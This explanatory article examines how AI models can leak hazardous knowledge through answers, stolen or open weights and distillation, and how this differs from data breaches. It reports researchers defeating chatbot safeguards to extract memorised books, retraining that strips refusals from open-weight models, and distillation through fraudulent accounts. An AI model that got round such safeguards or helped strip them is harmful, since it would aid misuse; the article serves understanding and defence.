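# How AI Models Leak Hazardous Knowledge, and Why It Differs from a Data Breach

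## What does it mean for an AI model to leak hazardous knowledge?

An AI model leaks hazardous knowledge when it gives someone knowledge that they should not have and that would materially help them cause large-scale harm. The knowledge can leak through the model's answers or when somebody obtains a copy of the model. Most research on the problem is about how large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might help people with biological and chemical weapons.

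The word "leak" comes from data security. If a thief breaks into a shop's computers and copies the customer database, an investigator can open the file and list whose addresses were taken. A chatbot can leak hazardous knowledge without any break-in. Someone with an ordinary account asks about a dangerous laboratory method, and the chatbot explains it, clears up a misunderstanding and answers follow-up questions. The company may have no document that describes the method, and may not have known that its model could explain it. Even if every fact in the answer was already published, the person can now attempt something they couldn't have attempted an hour earlier.

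### How the knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength. These strengths, called weights, determine what the model does. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs the network over a vast body of text, and a training algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of that text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training sets of billions or trillions of examples and runs that occupy tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months.

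A model trained on text from across the internet learns from virology papers, chemistry textbooks and write-ups of software flaws unless the developer removes them. It stores what it learns in one very large set of numbers, with no separate section for virology. The model memorises some passages word for word, but it can also explain a method without copying any one source.

After this initial training, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of data. This may be to make it good at a particular job, or to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Many developers then build a product around the model, with filters that screen its inputs and outputs.

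How a developer releases a model determines who can access its weights. Users of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude 4, can reach it only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Between these two, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model without handing over its weights, and some publish weights under licences that restrict their use, though a licence would do little to stop someone planning a mass killing.

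### Which knowledge counts

Knowledge is hazardous if it would materially help someone cause harm, regardless of who owns it or whether it is secret. A single fact seldom helps that much. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that the safeguards around its model Claude Opus 4 are not meant to stop people extracting commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. Its discussions with biosecurity experts had instead raised concern about help with processes that take a long time and need repeated consultation. Looking up a formula is easier than finding an adviser who will pick out the relevant papers, adapt them to the equipment at hand and work out why yesterday's attempt failed. Bengio and colleagues likewise grant that much of the information is already online, but argue that AI changes how quickly a novice can find it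 and put it in context.

Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A good answer to a question about the weaknesses of national plans for biological emergencies would help both a civil defence planner and an attacker. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) makes the same point about skills, noting that a model that can reason over biological data and guide experiments may speed up vaccine design and may also help people with minimal expertise recreate a biological threat. Banning whole topics therefore blocks legitimate uses along with harmful ones. Anthropic still blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its model Fable 5 in 2026 because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

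People writing about chatbots often use "toxic" to mean abusive. When applied to knowledge, the word means dangerous, and a polite, accurate, well-organised reply can be the most dangerous kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers hate speech and harassment under general content policies, and weapons knowledge under a separate framework for severe harm.

Developers and governments watch much the same domains, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and, generally, cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* for its Gemini 3 Pro model includes both among four areas of severe risk, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities first. Biology gets the most attention, and most of what is known about leakage comes from it. Anthropic's first real-time filters for Claude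 Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues find that chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones.

Cybersecurity is a somewhat different case, because telling someone how to attack is only part of the danger. A model can also do the work itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

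### Two exits: the answers and the weights

Almost anyone with an internet connection can get answers from a popular chatbot. If the model is closed, however, its developer can train it to decline requests, screen questions and replies, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. The model also releases knowledge only one reply at a time, so a would-be attacker has to keep coming back and risks being noticed each time.

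Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, but only a few of the developer's staff should have access to the weights of a closed model, which thieves may want to steal. For this reason, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* separates deployment measures, which guard against misuse of the model in service, from security controls, which protect the weights. Anthropic counts more than 100 of these controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them all and would probably set off an alarm first. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

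Anyone who has a model's weights can also get its answers, on a private machine with no outside filter or monitor and no account that anyone could close. They can also train the model further to remove behaviors that the developer put in. The developer cannot recall the weights. A hosting site may delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but copies on private disks remain. A developer can correct a mistake in a closed model later, but cannot undo the publication of weights, even if people find uses for them that nobody foresaw.

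Knowledge can also leak from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, one. Bengio and colleagues observe that this can spread advanced capabilities even when the stronger model is closed. Hazardous knowledge in the answers of a well-guarded model may thus end up in weights that somebody else controls.

### Refusing and not knowing

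A model may fail to give a dangerous answer because it refuses to or because it doesn't know one. Here, a model "knows" a method if its weights enable it to describe the method correctly in response to at least one possible request, without looking anything up, whether or not it understands the method.

Refusal is a trained habit. Developers usually instil it by fine-tuning, after pretraining has already put the knowledge into the weights, and the knowledge stays there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves them intact underneath. Further training on a task that calls for a hidden capability revives it with few examples. This is why refusal protects open-weight models so poorly. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred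 steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo even the techniques that researchers designed to resist tampering. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data makes a model more resistant to hostile retraining. The same researchers trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents related to dual-use biology, so the models had little chance to learn the subject. An attacker who retrains such a model has to teach it the subject rather than restore knowledge it already has. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. However, they were small compared with the leading laboratories' models, and the tests covered proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous knowledge that tends to go with the hazardous kind. The result therefore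 demonstrates the principle more than it measures how well filtering would work on frontier models.

However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it with the question, as a search tool might, so a model can lack facts and still be able to read and apply them.

Refusal and ignorance are easy to confuse because the user may get no answer in either case. An ignorant model may also give a fluent but wrong answer, which a novice will not always notice. Counting refusals therefore tells a tester little about what knowledge the weights contain. Google DeepMind tested the capabilities of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think without the extra protections it added for release, which is a sensible way to find out what needs protecting.

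Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a model is not always the better choice, because a developer can relax a safeguard for some people while keeping it for others, but cannot give anyone access to knowledge the model never acquired. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain filters, and OpenAI is preparing fuller access for vetted institutions. OpenAI also trains its models to answer many dual-use questions from the general public with a high-level explanation and no actionable steps, although the models still have the detailed knowledge. A laboratory working on vaccines would get little from a model that had never learned virology. Refusal backed by filters is therefore defensible for a closed model, but not for one with open weights, because anyone with the skill to retrain it can exempt themselves from the safeguards. Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished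 models, and have found it hard to make the removal last.

### Why developers began to treat the risk as live in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic's policy requires these protections when a model reaches that threshold, and also when the company has not yet established that the model is well below it. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 reached the threshold. It had released the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the belief that it was far enough below the threshold, but Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

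OpenAI announced in June that it expected forthcoming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology, meaning they could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for users, as having reached that level, though it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence of this. It later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. On 1 August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios to trigger an early alert, and that it needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the critical level.

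None of these companies had found that a model had helped anyone build a weapon, but they could no longer show that it would not, and their policies required them to act on that basis. Outsiders could check little of the reasoning, because the companies were judging their own products and withheld details of the threats they had in mind to avoid helping anyone carry them out.

Bengio and colleagues record the decisions of 2025 but remain cautious about what they imply. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, a task that takes much more than reciting textbook facts. But they also note that making a weapon requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, which some experts think still pose serious obstacles for novices. Trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with the internet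 alone, had given mixed results, and laws and treaties restrict the experiments that would settle the question.

By 2026 at least one developer, Anthropic, had judged, with some uncertainty, that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, though it could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel one. Anthropic gives direct access to the model only to vetted people and organisations. It wrote that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

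## Is hazardous knowledge stored in a model the way memorised text is?

Some hazardous knowledge may be stored as memorised text, but the knowledge that most worries developers probably isn't. A model can recite a memorised paragraph from a virology paper, but when it explains in its own words why a laboratory step went wrong, it is drawing on facts from many documents and may combine them into a conclusion that none of them contains. Researchers can test for memorised text quite precisely by comparing the output with the original. These tests miss learned facts and conclusions the model has worked out, because there is no original text to compare them with.

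### Text stored word for word

Memorisation means that a model has stored a particular piece of its training data in its weights, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce that piece in its output. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses the difference because a model may have memorised a passage that nobody manages to extract. A failed attempt at extraction therefore does not show that the passage was not memorised. But if the model reproduces a long enough passage without access to a copy of the text, the words must have been stored in its weights.

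Researchers usually count a match as "long enough" if it runs to at least 50 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Fifty tokens come to about 37 English words. Shorter matches are weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can produce a common phrase such as "at the end of the day" without having memorised any particular novel that contains it.

Length matters so much because the probabilities multiply. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability that it will produce a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it:

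p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

Suppose a text is so predictable that the model gives each correct token a 90% chance. It will produce a given run of five tokens 59% of the time, a run of 50 about 0.5% of the time, and a run of 100 about 0.003% of the time. Ordinary prose is much less predictable, so a model that reliably produces the right 50 tokens has almost certainly stored them.

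In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much 14 open-weight models had memorised of 200 books. They moved along each book in overlapping stretches of 100 tokens and calculated the probability that a model, given the first half of a stretch, would continue with exactly the second half. They counted the passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model has to give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average to reach it.

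Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, though on average it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that the 200 books came from. The researchers started with the opening words of the Harry Potter book and got the model to write out a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. They could not recover even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author who was suing Meta, from any of the models.

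An average rate reveals very little about a particular document, so a developer has to test a dangerous protocol directly to find out whether a model has memorised it. Popular books were often the most heavily memorised, and the researchers suspected that copies and quotations elsewhere on the internet had contributed. Few specialist protocols are copied and quoted that widely, so they are probably closer to *Sandman Slim* than to Harry Potter in how much of them a model memorises, though the study tested only books.

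A developer's training choices also affect how much a model memorises. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. Within the Llama series, newer models typically memorised more than older ones of the same size.

To check whether the method was mistaking lucky guesses for memory, Cooper and colleagues ran it on books that came out in 2025, after the cut-off for Llama 3.1's training data. This was a negative control, a test on material where the true answer must be zero. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages in one novel had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being reproduced by the model.

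If anything, the method underestimates how much memorised text can be extracted. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with longer stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share they could recover rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with a word or a comma changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allowed for such small differences, and the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from the open-weight model OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

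All of these were plain text predictors that their developers had not turned into chatbots. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) tested four commercial models that had safeguards. In their best runs on the first Harry Potter book, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to defeat the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok, and GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after the first chapter.

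These figures do not rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Harry Potter is also not typical, as most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. But the results confirm for text what fine-tuning studies had suggested more generally, that training a model to refuse does not remove what it has learned. The companies had trained Claude and GPT-4.1 to decline such requests, but the books were still in the weights.

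### What counts as a valid test

Careless tests can produce much higher figures. Cooper's 2026 note is mainly a criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 and reported that a model could then reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. That figure counts every match of five words or more, pooled across 100 attempts at each excerpt. In 24 of the 243 book–model pairs, the paper's measure counted between 20% and 51% of the book as memorised, although no single attempt had reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its target excerpt.

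The model may also have produced some of the matching phrases without having memorised them. The researchers gave it a detailed summary of each excerpt, with the events in order, and asked it to write the passage. If a summary mentions two characters, a marsh and a late-night walk, a good writer may use some of the book's phrases without ever having read it. The researchers discounted phrases that the model had copied whole from the summary, but not phrases it could have assembled from words scattered through the summary.

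Cooper argues that the authors should have run the entire procedure on books published after the models were trained, to see how high the score would go without memorisation. Their control instead kept the same books and changed the fine-tuning material. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in this control, though the authors described its results as "near-zero extraction".

Cooper does not dispute that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text, and accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper objects to the headline figure and to the claim that users could read books this way instead of buying them. Researchers who use a test to support a claim about practical risk should also report what the test cost. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500 or more and produced scattered fragments that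 nobody could put in order without owning the book.

The same faults could spoil a test for hazardous knowledge. If a tester's question already contains most of a method, a model that fills in the rest may only be rearranging what the tester supplied. A leak is also much less dangerous if producing it takes thousands of dollars and the original document than if anyone curious can produce it for free.

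### Do the weights contain the works? The courts disagree

Judges have had to rule on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Munich court held that memorised works inside a model can be infringing copies, as can the model's outputs. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

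GEMA won a second case in Munich, against the AI music company Suno. Rath reported on 31 July that Suno would have to pay damages (*Klage der Gema*, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that if people can get a song out of a model, the model has copied it. The court compared the weights to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but is still a copy.

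The High Court in London had taken the opposite view in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but held that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). In the judge's view, the weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal.

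The courts disagree about the law, but perhaps less about the facts. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the London court found, on the evidence before it, that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held copies of Getty's pictures. The Munich court had evidence that a model could reproduce songs from its training data. Both findings could be correct, since a single model can store all of one book and almost nothing of another.

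The appeal rulings will have little bearing on hazardous knowledge, whoever wins, because copyright protects the wording of a text and leaves everyone free to restate its facts. If a court ordered a company to destroy a model that had memorised a chemistry textbook, the company could comply and then train another that could explain the same chemistry without repeating any of the book's sentences.

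### Facts that come from everywhere

Cookery books, physics textbooks, hiking forums and the instructions on packets of rice all mention that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. A model trained on all of them can explain the effect to a child, or work out why someone's lentils are still hard in La Paz, without reciting any of its sources.

Each document that a model trains on slightly changes a great many weights, and later documents change the same weights again. How much a document changes them depends on their values at that point, and therefore on every earlier document. No single weight holds the boiling point of water, and nobody can subtract the contribution of one cookery book from the finished weights. The developer could retrain the model from the beginning without that book, but the model would still learn the boiling point from thousands of other sources.

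In a control test for their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data contained no whole copyrighted books, could continue passages in four places in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and they very probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. Leaving Coates's book out of that data therefore did not keep those words out of the model.

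Memorised quotations have a fixed wording, so a developer could search the training data for every copy. Two documents that state the same fact may not share a phrase or even a language, so a search for a fact has to recognise what a passage means, and it will miss some. Developers who filter training data therefore remove whole topics instead. This is presumably more practical for specialist virology, which comes from a limited literature, than for everyday knowledge such as how to cook rice, which appears in many kinds of text.

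A model that states facts in new sentences scores zero on a test for memorised text. Evidence that a model rarely repeats its training data is therefore reassuring for novelists worried about copying, and perhaps for people whose private details were in the data, but it does not show that the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

### Conclusions that no document contains

Even if a developer removes every document that states a fact from the training data, the remaining documents may contain hints from which a model can work it out. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tests this with harmless facts. Its motivating example is a developer who deletes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact but leaves in text that implies it, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

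In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Paris, for example, might become "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short examples for each city, each giving the distance or compass direction between the hidden city and a known one. One example might put City 50337 at 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No example included the hidden city's real name or location. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not simply pick a close neighbour, and the researchers changed the distances slightly in case it had memorised the true ones.

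A person with a globe could solve this. The distance from Sydney places the hidden city on a circle around Sydney. The distance from Lima gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and the distance from Cape Town will usually show which point is right. The person would then see that Paris is at that point. The model had no globe, and its training data gave the distances one at a time, mixed with those for the other four cities.

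After training, the researchers asked the model which city the code name stood for, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing first. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten trained copies of GPT-3.5 and all five cities. It could also often pick out a food eaten there from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, which required combining the hidden location with what it had already learned about France or Japan.

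The model seems to have made the inference during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in an ordinary GPT-3.5's prompt along with the question, and again did not let it reason before answering, it essentially failed. The fine-tuned model could identify City 50337 as Paris even though a developer searching the fine-tuning data would have found no statement of that fact.

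The other four tasks in the study used coins and arithmetic, and the results were uneven.

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Results of single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy overall, but the probabilities that the models gave told a 70% coin from an 80% coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
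| Functions | A number that went into a hidden formula, and the number that came out | The formula | GPT-3.5 wrote correct definitions for most of the simple formulas and struggled with more complicated ones |
| Mixture of functions | Numbers from one of two formulas, neither of which had a name | Which two formulas were in use | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were even or odd | The hidden values | GPT-3.5 gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average, where guessing would give 50% |

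GPT-3.5 beat the researchers' baselines on every task, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. But performance varied widely between training runs and with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way, because a real case would require much more complex reasoning. Their data also made the task unusually easy, because thousands of examples pointed to one hidden answer, whereas hints about a censored fact in pretraining data would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents.

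In later work, the ability still looked unreliable. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained the newer GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any samples of their conversation. Pangolin always answered in German, Axolotl used words that begin with vowels, and the third gave only wrong yes-or-no answers. The researchers then showed GPT-4o a conversation in one of these styles and asked it for its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin, but it mostly failed with the other two, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give Axolotl's name. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

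These experiments tested whether a model can draw a conclusion from hints in its training without writing out its reasoning. A model can reach a new conclusion much more easily by working at length on a problem that somebody gives it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are also far weaker than the models of late 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models would infer.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were already present in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or explain how the work was divided between the models and the people testing them. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for quantum-resistant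 cryptography are unaffected.

The statement does not discuss training data, but a model can hardly have memorised a weakness that nobody had published. Filtering the training data would not have helped much either, because a developer could remove every paper about attacks on cryptography and still leave the number theory and algebra that a capable model might use to work out a new attack. Removing that mathematics as well would make the model of little use to anyone in science.

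Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, as anyone would with a secret document. They also tightened security around their most capable models, and are strengthening the safeguards on both commercial and internal models so that these will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Restricting access to the findings would not be enough on its own, because someone else with a comparable model could make similar discoveries. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

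## How does this differ from an ordinary data leak?

An ordinary data leak exposes particular information that somebody meant to keep private. IBM's *What is data leakage?* gives the example of a badly configured cloud server that lets strangers read people's personal details. (Machine-learning researchers also use "data leakage" for an unrelated mistake, in which a model gets information during development that it shouldn't have, and so does better in tests than in real use.) A chatbot that explains a dangerous but published laboratory method exposes nothing private, so most defences against data leaks don't help. They work much better for protecting a file, such as the model's weights.

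Security specialists try to preserve a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on data protection, explains that confidentiality means only the right people can get at the data, integrity means nobody has wrongly altered them, and availability means authorised users can reach them when needed. A security incident is any event that compromises one of the three. When a chatbot answers a customer's question about a pathogen from published papers, the service is available, its data are intact, and confidentiality is preserved because nobody needs permission to read those papers. By this definition, no security incident has occurred, even if the customer is planning an attack.

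### Four cases compared

| | Stolen customer database | Chatbot repeats a person's address | Stolen weights of a closed model | Chatbot explains published but dangerous science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an owner and a secret? | Yes | The person has legal rights over the address, which may or may not be secret | Yes | No |
| Who suffers? | The customers and the company | That person | The developer, and perhaps strangers later | Strangers, if an attack follows |
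| Was the access unauthorised? | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Usually not |
| Can anyone list what leaked? | Yes, record by record | Yes | The file, but not all the knowledge in it | The answer, but not what else the model could explain |
| Can logs show the leak? | Often | Yes, if someone knows what to look for | Often, as the data leave the network | They show the words, but not what the user will do with them |
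| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, by replacing passwords and card numbers | The developer can block the address in future answers | No | The developer can block future answers, but the user keeps the knowledge |
| Is it a personal data breach under EU law? | Yes | Arguable | Only if the weights contain personal data | No |

Data security depends on an owner who decides who may see the data. A shop can decide which customer files its staff may open because it owns the files. Nobody owns the chemistry of nerve agents, so nobody can give or refuse permission to know it. A developer can decide what its own chatbot will explain, but this doesn't affect other companies' chatbots or libraries.

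After an ordinary leak, the company can usually work out which customers it has harmed, notify them and offer them credit monitoring. When a chatbot has explained how to grow a pathogen, its developer can't identify anyone to notify. The possible victims are the people who would be near an attack that will probably never happen, and they may never have used the chatbot or appeared in its training data.

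Access controls check who is asking, but a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may both have valid accounts and ask the same question. The difference is what they intend to do with the answer. Ordinary security practice applies better when the attacker tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, which *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* counts as an attack on the system. But the answer is just as dangerous if the model gives it in response to a direct question.

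Investigators of a database theft can compare the stolen file with the original, but a model has no comparable record of what it contains. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can treat a training dataset much like a database and delete a particular paper on virus design before training starts, but cannot delete it from the finished weights in the same way.

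A closed chatbot can have more detailed logs than a database. A database log may show that an account downloaded 40,000 records, while a chatbot's log can hold every word of every conversation. But somebody still has to judge whether those words helped the user do something dangerous, which is harder when each answer is harmless alone but the answers are dangerous together. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no log.

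Nobody can recall a stolen database or leaked knowledge, but a database's owner can make some of its contents useless. When a configuration error exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's internal data in 2023, the files included passwords and private keys, according to IBM, and a company can replace both. A developer can't do the same with leaked knowledge of chemistry, because the chemistry stays the same. It can change its chatbot to refuse the next person who asks, as a software company patches a flaw, but the first person still knows the answer.

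### What counts as a breach under the GDPR

Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or that lets someone see or obtain the data without authorisation. Personal data means information about an identifiable person. A breach therefore requires both a security failure and an effect on such information.

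The stolen customer database meets both conditions. The company generally has to tell its regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach and, where possible, estimate how many people and records it affected. If the risk to those people is high, the company has to tell them too.

A chatbot that reveals a person's home address in reply to an ordinary question has disclosed personal data, but there may have been no security failure. A lawyer could argue that the model did what its training prepared it to do. The person may have other remedies, including the right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, although Bogen and colleagues note that experts still disagree about how this right applies to models. Erasure also achieves less than it would with a database, because deleting an address from the training data does not change a model already trained on it.

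Whether stealing a model's weights counts as a personal data breach depends on what the model has memorised. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should judge each model separately. Stealing a model that had memorised people's addresses could therefore be a personal data breach, while stealing one trained only on chemistry textbooks would be a serious crime but not a breach of personal data.

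The chatbot's explanation of published science meets neither part of the test. Nobody breached the developer's security, and a description of a microbe is not personal data. If the user had tricked the model into answering, one could argue that security had failed, but the answer would still contain no personal data. The developer therefore has no duty under the GDPR to report the answer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But it defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, so a dangerous answer that nobody has acted on yet would probably not count.

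### Guarding the weights

Weight theft is the case a company's security staff would find most familiar. The developer has a secret file, the thief has no right to it, and copying it takes time and may leave traces. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* sorts defences by purpose, and most of them suit weights well. Encryption and strict limits on access help prevent theft, and alarms can detect unusual copying. A decoy server that appears to hold something valuable can draw an intruder away from the real file. Because any one defence may fail, developers use several that overlap.

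Recovery measures are the exception. A backup restores data that an attacker has destroyed or locked, but a developer whose weights have been copied still has the model. The developer can at least test it to find out what the thief's identical copy can do, though testing will not uncover everything.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the systems that hold weights and proposes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to take them down but could not delete the copies people had already made.

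Guarding one model's weights also does not stop another developer from publishing a model with similar abilities. In November 2026, two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer rated the model as comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous to release five months earlier. Anyone can download the Zhipu model's weights, and the committees estimated that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

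If that comparison is right, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders only a few months before anyone could download a model with comparable skills. That time may still be valuable, because defenders can use it to fix the flaws such a model would find.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without access to its weights. The rival gives the model many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The two models may differ in design and size. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method that leading companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission.

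Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That averages fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account, so if the exchanges were spread evenly, each account could have looked like a busy programmer's.

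The US government made similar accusations. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and of making this the core of how they develop AI. At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

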